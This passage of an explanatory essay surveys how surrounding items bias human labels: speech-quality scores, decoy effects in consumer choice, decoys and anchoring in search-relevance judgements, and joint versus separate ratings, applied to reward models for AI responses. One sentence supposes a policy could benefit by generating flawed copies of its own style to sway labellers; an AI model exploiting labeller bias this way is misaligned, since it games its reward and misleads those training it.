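Across all this work, the voices' rankings are more stable than their scores. In their 2021 test, Cooper and Yamagishi compared the new scores with those from the original contests. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.98, but the scores typically differed by 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the contest. Wells, Aldana Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental evaluation of MOS, AB and BWS listening test designs*, also re-tested samples from the 2013 challenge, using ratings, choices between two samples, and choices of the best and worst in a group. They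 concluded that the three methods were broadly equally valid.

### Why ratings can fall while systems improve

Tacotron 2, a text-to-speech model from Google, scored lower in later papers than when it was introduced. Shen, Pang and colleagues (2017), in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions*, reported a score of 4.53, almost equal to the 4.58 for professional recordings. Cooper and Yamagishi found a score of 4.20 in a paper from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. They suggest that researchers may be unintentionally narrowing their tests by comparing each new system only with the best recent ones.

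Suppose each year's test has five systems evenly spaced in quality, and each year the worst drops out and a new one joins that is better than the rest. If listeners always spread their ratings across the full 1-to-5 scale, the systems get 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 every year, and the average stays at 3. A system that enters at the top gets a 5 in its first year, a 4 in its second and a 1 in its fifth, even though it hasn't changed. Real listeners only partly spread their ratings to fill the scale, so the actual decline would be slower.

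The Tacotron 2 figures are a poor test of this explanation, as Cooper and Yamagishi acknowledge. The listeners, sentences, training data, model configurations and rating-scale steps all differed, as did the vocoder, which produces the final sound. Training data may matter a lot. *A Linguistically Motivated Analysis of Intonational Phrasing in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2025) notes that Tacotron 2 scores much lower on LJSpeech, a public set of recordings, than in Google's original paper.

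The decline was also not steady. *Flowtron* (2020) reported a score of 3.52 for its own version of Tacotron 2 in the same year as the 4.20. It listed this beside a 4.27 for real speech, taken from a 2019 paper's listening test, but range-equalising bias makes it unsafe to compare scores from different tests.

Scores can fall for other reasons even when everyone hears the same set. In the 187-system test, the best Blizzard entry from 2010 scored 4.27, while the best from 2016 scored 3.63. Cooper and Yamagishi think this is probably because the contests supplied different voices for training. Ratings can also level off because good systems are already near the top of the scale, which *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating text-to-speech, calls saturation.

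An AI developer who has people score each new model's responses in a separate session could see the same flat line and wrongly conclude that its models had stopped improving. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers not to accept comparisons of scores from separate listening tests. To compare a new system with an old one, researchers should put both in the same test.

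## Decoys in consumer choice, and the dispute over how robust they are

In the speech tests, testing a voice with better ones lowered its rating but mostly did not change the ranking. Consumer researchers have studied a set effect that changes people's choices. In the classic result, adding a third option that hardly anyone wants, called a decoy, makes people more likely to pick whichever of the other two it resembles. Researchers call this the attraction effect. If it also occurs with AI responses, asking labellers for choices instead of ratings will not remove it.

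### The 1982 experiment

In *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) had 153 business students choose between products in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic film and television sets. The students knew only two things about each product, which for beer were the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating out of 100 from a blind taste test.

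| Beer | Price | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

The target is cheaper and the competitor tastes better, so people can reasonably disagree about which to buy. The decoy costs the same as the target but tastes worse. One option dominates another if it is better on at least one attribute and worse on none, so the target dominates the decoy. The competitor doesn't dominate the decoy, because it costs more.

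Only about 2% of choices went to decoys, but adding one raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points. The share rose in 18 of the 24 combinations of target and decoy. The average gain was 16 points for television sets, 13 for cars and only 2 for lotteries. One of the two beers had a 43% share without a decoy, 63% with one decoy and 35% with another. Between 33 and 40 students saw each version with a decoy, so the share measured with any one decoy is noisy.

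The effect was much smaller when the same people chose both with and without the decoys. Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed, and the target's share fell from 56% to 53%. Huber and colleagues suspect that many students repeated their earlier answers, which would have hidden part of the effect.

### How decoys break regularity and IIA

Most models of choice assume regularity: adding an option can't raise the share of an option that was already there. For any set $S$ that contains A, and any larger set $T$ that includes everything in $S$,

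$$P(A \mid S) \geq P(A \mid T)$$

Regularity is a weak requirement. Huber and colleagues quote the psychologist Duncan Luce, who wrote in 1977 that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet contradicted.

The Bradley-Terry model, extended to larger sets, always obeys regularity because every new option lowers all the existing shares, so no set of scores can reproduce a beer's rise from 43% to 63%. The rise also violates IIA, because the odds of choosing that beer over its rival increased from about 0.75 to at least 1.7.

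IIA can also fail while regularity holds, as when a near-duplicate takes votes mainly from the answer it resembles. Castillo notes that researchers have used "attraction effect" for two different results, only one of which violates regularity. A reward model can go wrong in either case, because its training depends on the odds of choosing one answer over another.

Dominance can distort Bradley-Terry scores even when people only see pairs. Suppose 98% of buyers prefer the target to the decoy, and buyers split evenly between the target and the competitor. Under Bradley-Terry, 98% must then also prefer the competitor to the decoy. But some buyers care mostly about price and would choose the decoy over the competitor, so the real figure might be 70%. No three scores can fit all three results, even though no third option influenced any buyer. The error comes from fitting the model to sound choices,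 but it would look like a set effect to anyone who had only the fitted scores.

### Compromise and similarity

Researchers usually discuss the attraction effect together with two others that also change the odds of choosing one existing option over another. The same pair of beers can illustrate all three, but the third beers in the last two rows are invented.

| Effect | Third beer | Which of the original beers gains on the other |
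|---|---|---|
| Attraction | $1.80, quality 40 | The cheaper one, which dominates the newcomer |
| Compromise | $1.00, quality 30 | The cheaper one, which is now in the middle |
| Similarity | $1.75, quality 49 | The dearer one, because the newcomer takes buyers from the cheaper one |

Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, illustrate the compromise effect with restaurants. A fairly expensive restaurant with good service becomes more popular when people can also choose a very expensive one with excellent service.

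Adding an option similar to an existing one can make people choose the existing one more often (the attraction effect) or less often (the similarity effect), depending on whether the new option is good enough to choose. Huber and colleagues think both effects are usually present, and that the attraction effect is visible only when very few people choose the new option. A second AI answer that is slightly worse than the first could therefore help or hurt the first, depending on how many labellers notice the difference.

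### Why a decoy might work

One explanation applies Parducci's range principle to each attribute separately. With only two beers, the target is at the bottom of the quality range and the competitor is at the top. Adding a decoy of quality 40 widens the range from 20 points to 30 and puts the target a third of the way up. If buyers add each beer's positions in the price and quality ranges, the target's total rises from 1 to 1.33 and the competitor's stays at 1.

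A decoy of quality 30 should work even better, since it brings the target's total to 1.5. But when Huber and colleagues tested moderate and extreme decoys of this kind, both raised the target's share by about 13 points, so stretching the range can't be the whole explanation.

A decoy might also change how much weight people give each attribute. A beer at $2.20 with a quality of 50 adds a third price to the list, which could draw attention to price, where the target does well. Decoys of this kind gained the target only 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

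Other explanations rely on people noticing that the target is plainly better than the decoy. If they compare options two at a time and count the wins, the target clearly beats the decoy, while it is unclear whether the competitor does. The decoy may also give buyers who want to save effort an easy reason to choose the target, since seeing that the target beats the decoy takes less thought than deciding whether 20 points of quality are worth 80 cents.

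### Realistic options and failed replications

By 2014 researchers had published dozens of attraction effects, nearly all with products described by numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 38 studies to test whether the effect also occurs without numerical descriptions. In 19 of these, people tasted, saw or read about at least one feature of the options. For example, they chose between apartments shown with photographs of the view, where the decoy had a dirty window, or between an apple and an orange, where the decoy was a mouldy orange. The samples ranged from 68 to 681 people. No decoy significantly raised the target's share, and one significantly lowered it. The share choosing one spring water fell from 70% to 52% when the researchers added another called Duck Fart.

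These studies differ from the classic ones in many ways, but the more convincing experiments kept the options the same and changed only how people saw one attribute. They showed a gamble's chance of winning as a shaded wheel instead of a percentage, and a television's quality as a sharp or blurry picture instead of a rating.

| Options | People | Target's share without and with decoy, numbers | Target's share without and with decoy, pictures |
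|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | 507 | 14% → 28% | 24% → 26% |
| Gambles, second study | 791 | 21% → 37% | 34% → 35% |
| Televisions | 240 | 33% → 57% | 53% → 35% |

The fall in the last row was not quite significant, and it did not recur when Frederick and colleagues repeated the television study with 4,033 web users.

The result of that larger study also depends on whether researchers look at shares or odds. With numerical ratings, the target's share barely moved, from 29% to 28%, so regularity held. But 16% of people chose the decoy and the competitor's share dropped from 71% to 56%, so the odds of choosing the target over the competitor rose from 0.41 to 0.50. Frederick and colleagues treated the people who chose the decoy as random clickers and, after adjusting for them, found a clear attraction effect with numbers and none with pictures.

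Their tests with verbal descriptions are the closest to AI responses. In one, 517 people chose between orange juices based on the price and a line about the taste, such as "Medium fresh-orange character mingled with faint processed-orange taste", and there was no attraction effect. In another, 199 people chose between restaurants described entirely in words, and the target's share rose from 47% to 49%. These samples are too small to rule out an effect of several percentage points, but an effect as large as the one with numerical gambles is unlikely.

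Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, also had trouble producing the effect. They made 91 attempts across 23 kinds of product and got 11 reliable results. Verbal descriptions and pictures both made the effect substantially smaller.

### Boundary conditions and reversals

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect was real but needed the right conditions. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava, 2025) summarises their reply. A decoy may fail if people already strongly prefer one of the main options, can't easily see that one option dominates the decoy, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or have strong feelings about the decoy. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson made a related objection in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*. He argued that other influences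 on a choice usually matter more, so it is no surprise when they outweigh the decoy.

This is a fair criticism of some of the 2014 studies. A person who dislikes oranges won't find an orange more appealing because there is a mouldy one next to it. The criticism is weaker for the gambles. Almost nobody chose the pictured decoy, so people apparently saw that it was worse, yet it had no effect on their choices between the other options. Trendl, Stewart and Mullett (2020), in *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice*, later designed a study of film choices to meet the conditions in the reply, and found an effect of almost exactly zero.

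Presenting options as numbers doesn't guarantee the attraction effect either. Liu and Trueblood had 199 online workers choose between counting jobs, which differed in the number of tasks and the number of objects in each. The workers saw both as plain numbers, yet their choices shifted away from the option that the decoy resembled, reversing the attraction effect. The compromise effect was also reversed. After a further experiment with consumer goods and gambles, Liu and Trueblood concluded that the reversal was quite robust.

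Some reversals may come from poorly made decoys. In earlier experiments, people picked the largest of three rectangles arranged in a triangle, and a decoy made them less likely to pick the rectangle it resembled. Rath and colleagues suspected that the decoy was too easy to tell apart from both other rectangles. They designed star shapes whose decoy was clearly worse than the target but harder to compare with the competitor. When 67 students judged the shapes in pairs, they were more accurate at telling the decoy from the target than from the competitor, by 18 points for stars and 8.5 points for rectangles. In sets of three, the stars produced a clear attraction effect in the 42 students whose data the researchers kept. The rectangles produced only a weak effect that could have been chance.

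The best recent evidence for the attraction effect comes from Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. The journal accepted the study's design before the team collected any data. The 2,293 participants chose between products in six categories, with the attributes shown as numbers or bar graphs. The effect was robust overall. For example, the target walking shoes received 62% of the choices that went to either main option, where 50% would mean no effect. The effect's strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or bars, but not on whether the table listed products in rows or columns.

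The results for bar graphs don't necessarily contradict the 2014 results for pictures, because a bar shows one attribute as an exact quantity and a photograph of a hotel room doesn't. Scatterplots also show exact quantities, and Aviz's *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) reports good evidence of the effect in two scatterplot experiments and an inconclusive result in a third.

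The order of the items can also hide the attraction effect. Hasan and colleagues describe a reanalysis of an experiment with rectangles shown in a row. The effect was small when averaged over all six arrangements, but it was strong in three and strongly reversed in the two where the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. Shuffling the items would balance these effects across a dataset, but individual labels would still be wrong, some favoring the target and others the competitor.

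Outside the laboratory, the decoy effect looks small. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, studied 3.6 million wine purchases from a British grocery chain. They looked at pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one with better online ratings. On days when the other wines on sale were on average worse than one of the pair on both price and rating, preference shifted by roughly 1%. The researchers had to infer what was on the shelf from what other customers bought that day, and many shoppers wouldn't have known the ratings, so the effect of a decoy that people notice could be larger.

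### Long texts

None of these experiments involved choosing between long answers. AI responses don't come with quality scores, so the labeller has to judge their accuracy, completeness and tone by reading them. In this respect, they are more like the orange-juice descriptions than the beers. An arbitrary third response will probably have little or no attraction effect on the other two.

Huber and colleagues expected dominance to matter less in complicated choices because people would find it harder to recognise. But they thought range effects might become stronger, since people can see an attribute's range at a glance. A labeller can see immediately which response is longest or has the most headings. A very long response could make a fairly long one look moderate, even if the labeller never compares their contents closely.

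Dominance is easier to see when one model writes all the responses, because two of them may be almost identical except for a mistake. Suppose two answers solve a programming problem the same way but one has an obvious bug, and a third uses a different method. The buggy answer is about as clear a decoy as text can provide, but its effect is hard to predict. It might make the working version look better, or it might make the labeller distrust the method both versions use. That distrust could be reasonable if the method tends to cause that kind of bug.

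A labelling interface can also reintroduce numbers, as InstructGPT's did by asking for scores before rankings. Frederick and colleagues tested something similar with 1,945 people. Among those who rated pictures of televisions before choosing, a decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. They found no such effect when people first estimated the chances in a gamble or scored descriptions of orange juice. Rating before ranking may therefore carry some risk of a decoy effect, but the evidence is limited.

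The possible effects vary widely in size. If two responses would otherwise split the vote evenly, a gain of 9 points, as in 1982, would add about 0.37 to the difference between their Bradley-Terry scores, while a gain of 1 point, as with the wines, would add about 0.04. Small effects in random directions would mostly add noise. A consistent bias could arise if one style of response often appeared beside flawed copies of itself, and a policy that produced such copies might benefit. Because the direction is uncertain, a developer can't subtract a standard correction for decoys. Relevance judgements of search results provide a closer test, since the people making them have to read documents.

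## Search-relevance labels distorted by decoys and anchoring

Search companies pay people to label how relevant a document is to a query. Developers use these labels to compare search engines and to train rankers, models that give each document a score for a query. The search engine then lists the documents in order of score. A ranker scores each document separately, as a reward model does with responses.

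Relevance labels are easier to check than preference labels because trained assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have already labelled hundreds of thousands of documents for TREC, its long-running series of search contests. Researchers can compare other people's labels with these to find out whether the surrounding documents made a label wrong rather than just different.

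### A decoy among documents

For *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) hired online workers to label web pages, news articles and medical papers from TREC collections. In the ordinary version of the task, a worker saw one topic and one document and marked the document relevant or not. These labels agreed with NIST's about 80% of the time.

In the decoy experiment, workers saw three documents on one screen and ranked them by relevance. One group saw documents A, B and C, and the other saw A, B and D.

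| Document | Relevant, according to NIST | How Eickhoff chose it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | At random |
| B | No | At random |
| C (decoy) | No | Similar to B, but a worse match for the topic |
| D (control) | No | Unlike both A and B |

There were 150 such sets, and the documents appeared in random order. In both groups, workers ranked A first most often. But they ranked B first with probability 0.35 when C was on the screen and 0.12 when D was. This difference is too large to be due to chance, even if only one worker judged each set.

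A rise of 23 percentage points is much bigger than the average of 9 in the original decoy experiment with consumer products. It is also surprising because these workers had only text to judge from, and the results for products described in words were weak.

Eickhoff had no condition with A and B alone, so the result could mean that C helped B, that D hurt B, or both. A rough calculation suggests that C caused most of the difference. Suppose workers judge each document separately, are right 80% of the time, and guess when their judgements leave a tie. They would put B first about 20% of the time against A alone, and about 15% of the time against A and D. The observed 12% is close to the 15% estimate, so D probably had no unusual effect. If 20% is about right for A and B alone, C also violated regularity by raising B's share, but confirming this would require the missing condition.

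C also seems to have made workers less likely to put the correct document, A, first. If workers in the control group put D first as often as B, they put A first about 76% of the time. With C on the screen, workers put A first at most 65% of the time.

It is less clear that C worked by being worse than B, as a decoy is supposed to. Eickhoff selected C with BM25, a standard formula that scores how well a document's words match a query. No one confirmed that C looked worse than B, and both were irrelevant. If workers couldn't tell which was worse, C being worse can't explain their choices.

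B's similarity to C might have been enough to make B look on topic. Suppose the topic is an ambiguous word like "jaguar", A is about the animal, and B and C are both about the car. A worker who sees two documents about cars may conclude that the topic is cars. Making C slightly better than B would be a good test. If workers favour B because it is better than C, B should lose its advantage, but if they favour B because C makes it look on topic, B should keep at least some of that advantage.

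AI labellers could make the same mistake when two of three answers agree. Agreement is good evidence when the sources are independent, but when one model writes all the answers, two may agree only because the model made the same error twice.

Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, describe Eickhoff's results as extreme cases because they came from interfaces and document sets designed to produce a bias. Evidence from more natural searches is weaker. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, looked for decoys in the records of three laboratory studies in which 103 people used commercial search engines for assigned tasks. They counted a result as having a decoy if a similar but much less relevant result appeared within five places of it. They compared these results with similar results that had no decoy.

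In two of the three studies, people clicked on results with and without a decoy about equally often. In the third, they clicked on 31% of results with a decoy and 18% of those without. After adjusting for the result's position, the task and the user, Chen and colleagues found that the odds of a click were higher for results with a decoy in all three studies, by 24%, 44% and 141%.

Relevance could explain much of this. A result had to be at least two levels more relevant than its decoy, so it couldn't come from the bottom two levels of the relevance scale, while a comparison result could. The statistical model didn't adjust for relevance, and people presumably click more on relevant results whether or not a decoy is nearby. Results with a decoy also got higher usefulness ratings, but this adds little evidence because every result that nobody clicked counted as zero.

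### Anchoring on the previous document

A decoy affects the choice between documents on one screen. Documents a person judged earlier can also affect a label, through anchoring. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 when the list began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to have made an initial estimate from the first few numbers and then adjusted it too little.

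Shokouhi, White and Yilmaz (2015), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Relevance Estimation*, tested whether a document's relevance label depends on the document judged before it. They took 400 queries from the data used to train Bing's ranker and chose a target document for each. They divided 220 professional assessors into three groups. One group judged only the targets, while the other two first judged another document for the same query. Three assessors labelled each document "Bad", "Good" or "Perfect", and the majority label was used.

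Assessors labeled target documents "Good" more often after a Good document than when they judged the targets alone, and "Perfect" more often after a Perfect one. After a Bad document, they labeled targets "Bad" less often. All three shifts were statistically significant, but the one after Good documents was by far the clearest. Thomas and colleagues call the overall effect moderate. They also cite Carterette and Soboroff's earlier analysis of TREC labels, in which marking one document relevant made the next 22% more likely to be marked relevant.

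Some of the pull towards "Good" and "Perfect" could come from differences between assessors. The same people labelled both documents in a pair, and generous assessors would tend to give both a high label. These differences can't explain the labels that followed "Bad" documents, because harsh assessors would have marked both "Bad".

Shokouhi and colleagues found a similar pattern in six weeks of Bing's search logs, using the time people spent on a page as a rough measure of its relevance. People who left the first result within 15 seconds left the second that quickly 44% of the time, compared with 18% for people who spent at least 30 seconds on the first. Part of this difference would exist even without anchoring, because impatient people tend to leave both pages quickly. Still, developers who hope to avoid labellers' biases by learning from users' behaviour may find anchoring there too.

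Thomas and colleagues looked for anchoring in more than 300,000 labels that almost 600 judges gave as part of Bing's routine work. The judges saw queries and documents in random order and used a five-point scale. Later labels in a session were 9% more likely than usual to be "bad" if the first was "bad", and 47% more likely to be "perfect" if the first was "perfect".

These figures probably overstate anchoring, because judges differed widely in how generous they were. Their typical scores ranged from 7 to 79 on a 100-point scale, and a judge who starts with "perfect" is likely to use it often. The better evidence for anchoring is that the effect faded, which differences in generosity wouldn't explain. The second label matched the first more often than the third did, and the match rate kept falling until it levelled off shortly after the tenth label.

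Judges also gave higher scores to pages from websites they had already seen. Each earlier page from the same site added about half a point out of 100. People who label AI responses may likewise come to like a model's style more as they see more of it, which would favour whichever model supplied most of the responses.

### Anchoring on a first guess

Eickhoff tested anchoring in a different way. Workers first saw only a topic and three facts about a document: its age, its length and a meaningless random number called the "k-Index". They had to guess from these whether the document was relevant. They then saw the document and could change their answer.

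Workers' first guesses were right 49% of the time, about chance, and their final answers were right 67% of the time. Workers who saw all the information at once were right 81% of the time. This gap would arise if the workers who guessed first kept their guess in about 44% of cases and judged the document with 81% accuracy in the rest.

Workers may have kept the guess because changing an answer takes effort, not because it influenced how they read the document. Eickhoff also showed workers the document first and the three facts second, and found no loss of accuracy. This result fits both explanations, because a lazy worker who judges the document first and then leaves the answer alone will also be accurate.

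The workers anchored on a guess about the same document, so this isn't an effect of the items shown together. But anchoring could matter for interfaces like InstructGPT's, where contractors gave scores and then a ranking, because a contractor who gave a hasty score might stick to it when ranking.

### When earlier items pull and when they push

Earlier items can also push a label away from them. In 2013 Scholer and colleagues controlled the quality of the first twenty documents that each assessor saw. As Thomas and colleagues summarise the experiment, assessors who started with high-quality documents gave lower labels to the next 28 than assessors who started with low-quality ones. The difference was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. (*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) takes up the same question for language models that label documents.)

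This is the same kind of contrast as in Parducci's experiments. Shokouhi and colleagues think it doesn't conflict with their own result, because twenty documents can change what an assessor expects from the rest, but a single document is unlikely to.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found both directions in existing datasets. They modelled each label as depending on the item's true value and on the same worker's previous label:

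$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 Y_{t-1} + \beta_2 G_t + \text{noise}$$

Here $Y_t$ is the worker's label for item $t$, $Y_{t-1}$ is the worker's previous label, and $G_t$ is an expert's label for item $t$. If workers judge every item on its own merits, $\beta_1$ is zero. It is positive if labels shift towards the previous label and negative if they shift away from it. For yes-or-no labels, the same terms predict the log odds.

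In two tasks with only two possible answers, workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, or which of two events came first. Among workers who didn't repeat one answer throughout, giving an answer cut the odds of giving it again on the next item by 17% in the first task and 40% in the second. This could be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a random series to alternate more than it does, so that after one "yes" they think a "no" is due.

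Mathur and colleagues found that when workers rated translations on a 100-point slider, each rating was biased towards the previous one. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring translation than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the ratings of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the translations in the same order. The bias was weaker later in the task, perhaps because workers had settled on how to use the scale. It was about six times as strong among workers who failed the quality checks as among good workers, although the estimate for good workers may be too low. The researchers had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the workers' average, which contained the same bias.

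They recommend giving each worker a different random order. The order still biases individual ratings, but not in the same way for every worker, so averaging over several workers can remove the bias. Many preference datasets have only one label per comparison, so they can't use this averaging.

Labels can also drift over a session. In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), 908 people labelled tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom. But annotators marked more than half of the early tweets as offensive, so later ones may have seemed mild by comparison. The data can't separate these explanations, because everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order.

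In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) interviewed annotators who had rated texts from fully objective to fully subjective. One annotator described a possible contrast effect, saying that after several subjective texts in a row, they might have begun to look for signs of objectivity and rated the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have.

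The previous item can bias a rating in two opposite directions at once. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, people rated the attractiveness of faces. Each extra point they had given the previous face raised the current rating by 0.21 points, but a previous face that really was more attractive lowered it. Feedback after each face weakened the pull toward the previous rating. The direction of the bias observed in other tasks may therefore depend on which effect is stronger.

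Similarity seems to affect whether a judgement moves towards the previous one or away from it. *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* cites an experiment in which judges scored gymnasts one after another. Scores moved towards the previous gymnast's if the judges thought the two shared a nationality, and away from it if they thought the nationalities differed. In a related explanation, Thomas and colleagues propose that people start from their last judgement and adjust it for the differences they notice. If the differences are small or hard to see, people adjust too little and the label stays close to the previous one.

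This suggests that a labeller who scores long, similar AI responses one at a time will give each a score too close to the previous one. After a long run of excellent responses, the labeller may score an ordinary one too low. These studies did not test AI responses, so both are guesses.

Showing each rater the items in a different random order averages out the pull from the previous item, since that pull depends on order. Shuffling doesn't remove contrast with the whole session, which depends largely on which items the session contains.

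The pull toward the previous rating can also reverse the order of ratings within a session, which Parducci's formula can't do when responses differ on a single quality. Suppose two responses deserve 5.0 and 4.8 on a seven-point scale with an average of 4. The first follows a response rated 2, and the second follows one rated 6. If the pull shifts each rating by 0.21 points for every point the previous rating is above or below average, and nothing offsets it, the two responses get 4.58 and 5.22, so the worse one is rated higher.

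In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form preferences on the spot, especially about ambiguous or value-laden questions. They worry that reward models will learn from variation caused by things like presentation order, though they expect labels to be more stable when one response is clearly better. Researchers can rarely check this in existing preference data because the datasets usually don't record what each rater had seen before (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*).

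### Effects on search engines

Eickhoff also measured how much the biased labels would mislead people who build search engines. Workers labelled 500 topic-document pairs from each of nine TREC contests under several procedures, with three workers per pair. Eickhoff used the labels from each procedure to rank 603 past entries from eight of the contests and compared the rankings with those based on NIST's labels.

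| Procedure | Agreement with NIST's labels | Average rank correlation with NIST's ranking of search systems |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Decoy | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Two-stage anchoring | 0.63 | 0.65 |

In the worst case, one of the medical contests, anchoring lowered the correlation to 0.53. A developer relying on those labels would often have picked the worse system.

It is uncertain how much of the damage to the labels the decoy caused, because the decoy condition also used a different format. Workers in the control condition gave yes-or-no answers about one document at a time. In the decoy condition they ranked three documents, and Eickhoff counted the top one as relevant and the other two as irrelevant. Under this rule, a worker who ranks B first creates two wrong labels, one for B and one for A. A fairer control would have used the same ranking task with the unrelated document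 D in place of the decoy.

Eickhoff next trained two kinds of ranker on the labels: LambdaMART, which combines many small decision trees, and DRMM, a neural network. The table gives their scores on nDCG, a measure that reaches 1 when the most relevant documents are at the top of the list. All scores use NIST's labels as the standard. The last column is for BM25, which needs no training.

| Documents | Ranker | NIST labels | Control labels | Decoy labels | Anchoring labels | BM25 |
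|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | LambdaMART | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Web | DRMM | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Medical | LambdaMART | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Medical | DRMM | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| News | LambdaMART | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| News | DRMM | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

BM25 is an old word-matching formula that doesn't need relevance labels. Rankers trained on anchoring labels did worse than BM25 in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other. Those trained on decoy labels did worse in three, and those trained on control labels never did worse.

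Ordinary labeling mistakes also make rankers worse. The control labels disagreed with NIST's about a fifth of the time, and the rankers trained on them scored between 0.02 and 0.08 lower than those trained on NIST's. Eickhoff didn't test control labels with extra random errors added, so it isn't clear whether decoys and anchoring do more harm than the same number of random errors.

There is some reason to think that a ranker won't learn the labeling errors that decoys cause. Those errors will be effectively random in the training data unless certain kinds of document often appear beside inferior lookalikes.

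## The same AI responses rated alone and rated side by side

The simplest way to look for a set effect is to have people judge two items separately and then together. AI responses are commonly labeled both ways, with ratings of single responses and choices within pairs. Experiments with consumer products show that seeing both items can reverse which one people prefer.

### Why seeing both options can reverse a preference

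Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary. Students who saw only the smaller one offered about $24, while those who saw only the larger one offered about $20. That $4 gap could be chance, but the shift between seeing both dictionaries and seeing only one was too large to be chance.

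Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. People who see only one dictionary therefore judge it mostly by its cover, while people who see both notice that one has twice as many entries.

Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999). They had 294 students rate a university applicant from 0 to 10, and each student saw one score from an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave average ratings of 5.1 for a score of 1,100 and 5.8 for 1,400. Students who knew that these were the worst and best possible scores gave averages of 3.0 and 8.3. As in Parducci's theory, people need a range to judge a value, and a second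 option gives them at least part of that range.

If a missing range causes the reversal, supplying the range should remove it. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held more discs, and the other had less distortion and so better sound.

| What students knew about distortion | What they saw | Average offer: 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | Average offer: 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
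|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Both players | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One player | $212 | $256 |
| Usual range is 0.002% to 0.012% | Both players | $222 | $186 |
| Usual range is 0.002% to 0.012% | One player | $222 | $177 |

Students who knew the range preferred the player with better sound either way.

People who judge options separately can even prefer one that is plainly worse. Hsee (1998) found that they valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact dishes and a few broken ones. SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a conference talk about a replication with 403 people, reports the same kind of effect in separate judgements, but weaker evidence that people prefer the larger option when they see both.

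The theory predicts that spelling and layout will count for more when people see a single AI response, because these are easy to judge alone, and that completeness will count for more when they see two together. A reader may not notice that an answer leaves out a drug's main side effect until another answer mentions it.

People also give a different kind of answer when they rate one response than when they choose between two. Hsee and colleagues call this the evaluation scale and distinguish it from the evaluation mode, which is whether people see the options separately or together. The dictionary experiment changed only the mode, since everyone named a price. Changing only the scale can also reverse preferences. In an experiment by Nowlis and Simonson that Hsee and colleagues describe, everyone saw several microwave ovens at once. People who chose one favoured cheap models, while people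 who rated each oven favoured expensive ones. A disagreement between single ratings and pairwise choices could therefore come from the change in mode or the change in scale.

### Ratings and choices from different people

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of label for responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. The human raters were 26 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Thirteen rated 1,000 responses one at a time, from 1 to 7. The other 13 saw the same responses as 500 pairs, and either picked the better response in each pair or marked the two as equal. They were told on screen to use the "equal" option sparingly.

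Four workers judged each item, and the team combined the labels of three, taking the majority for choices. For ratings, it seems to have rounded the average to a whole number, which would produce many ties.

GPT-3.5 Turbo also labelled about 42,000 pairs in both formats. It had to choose a winner each time, but the team showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed, which happened in 47% of pairs.

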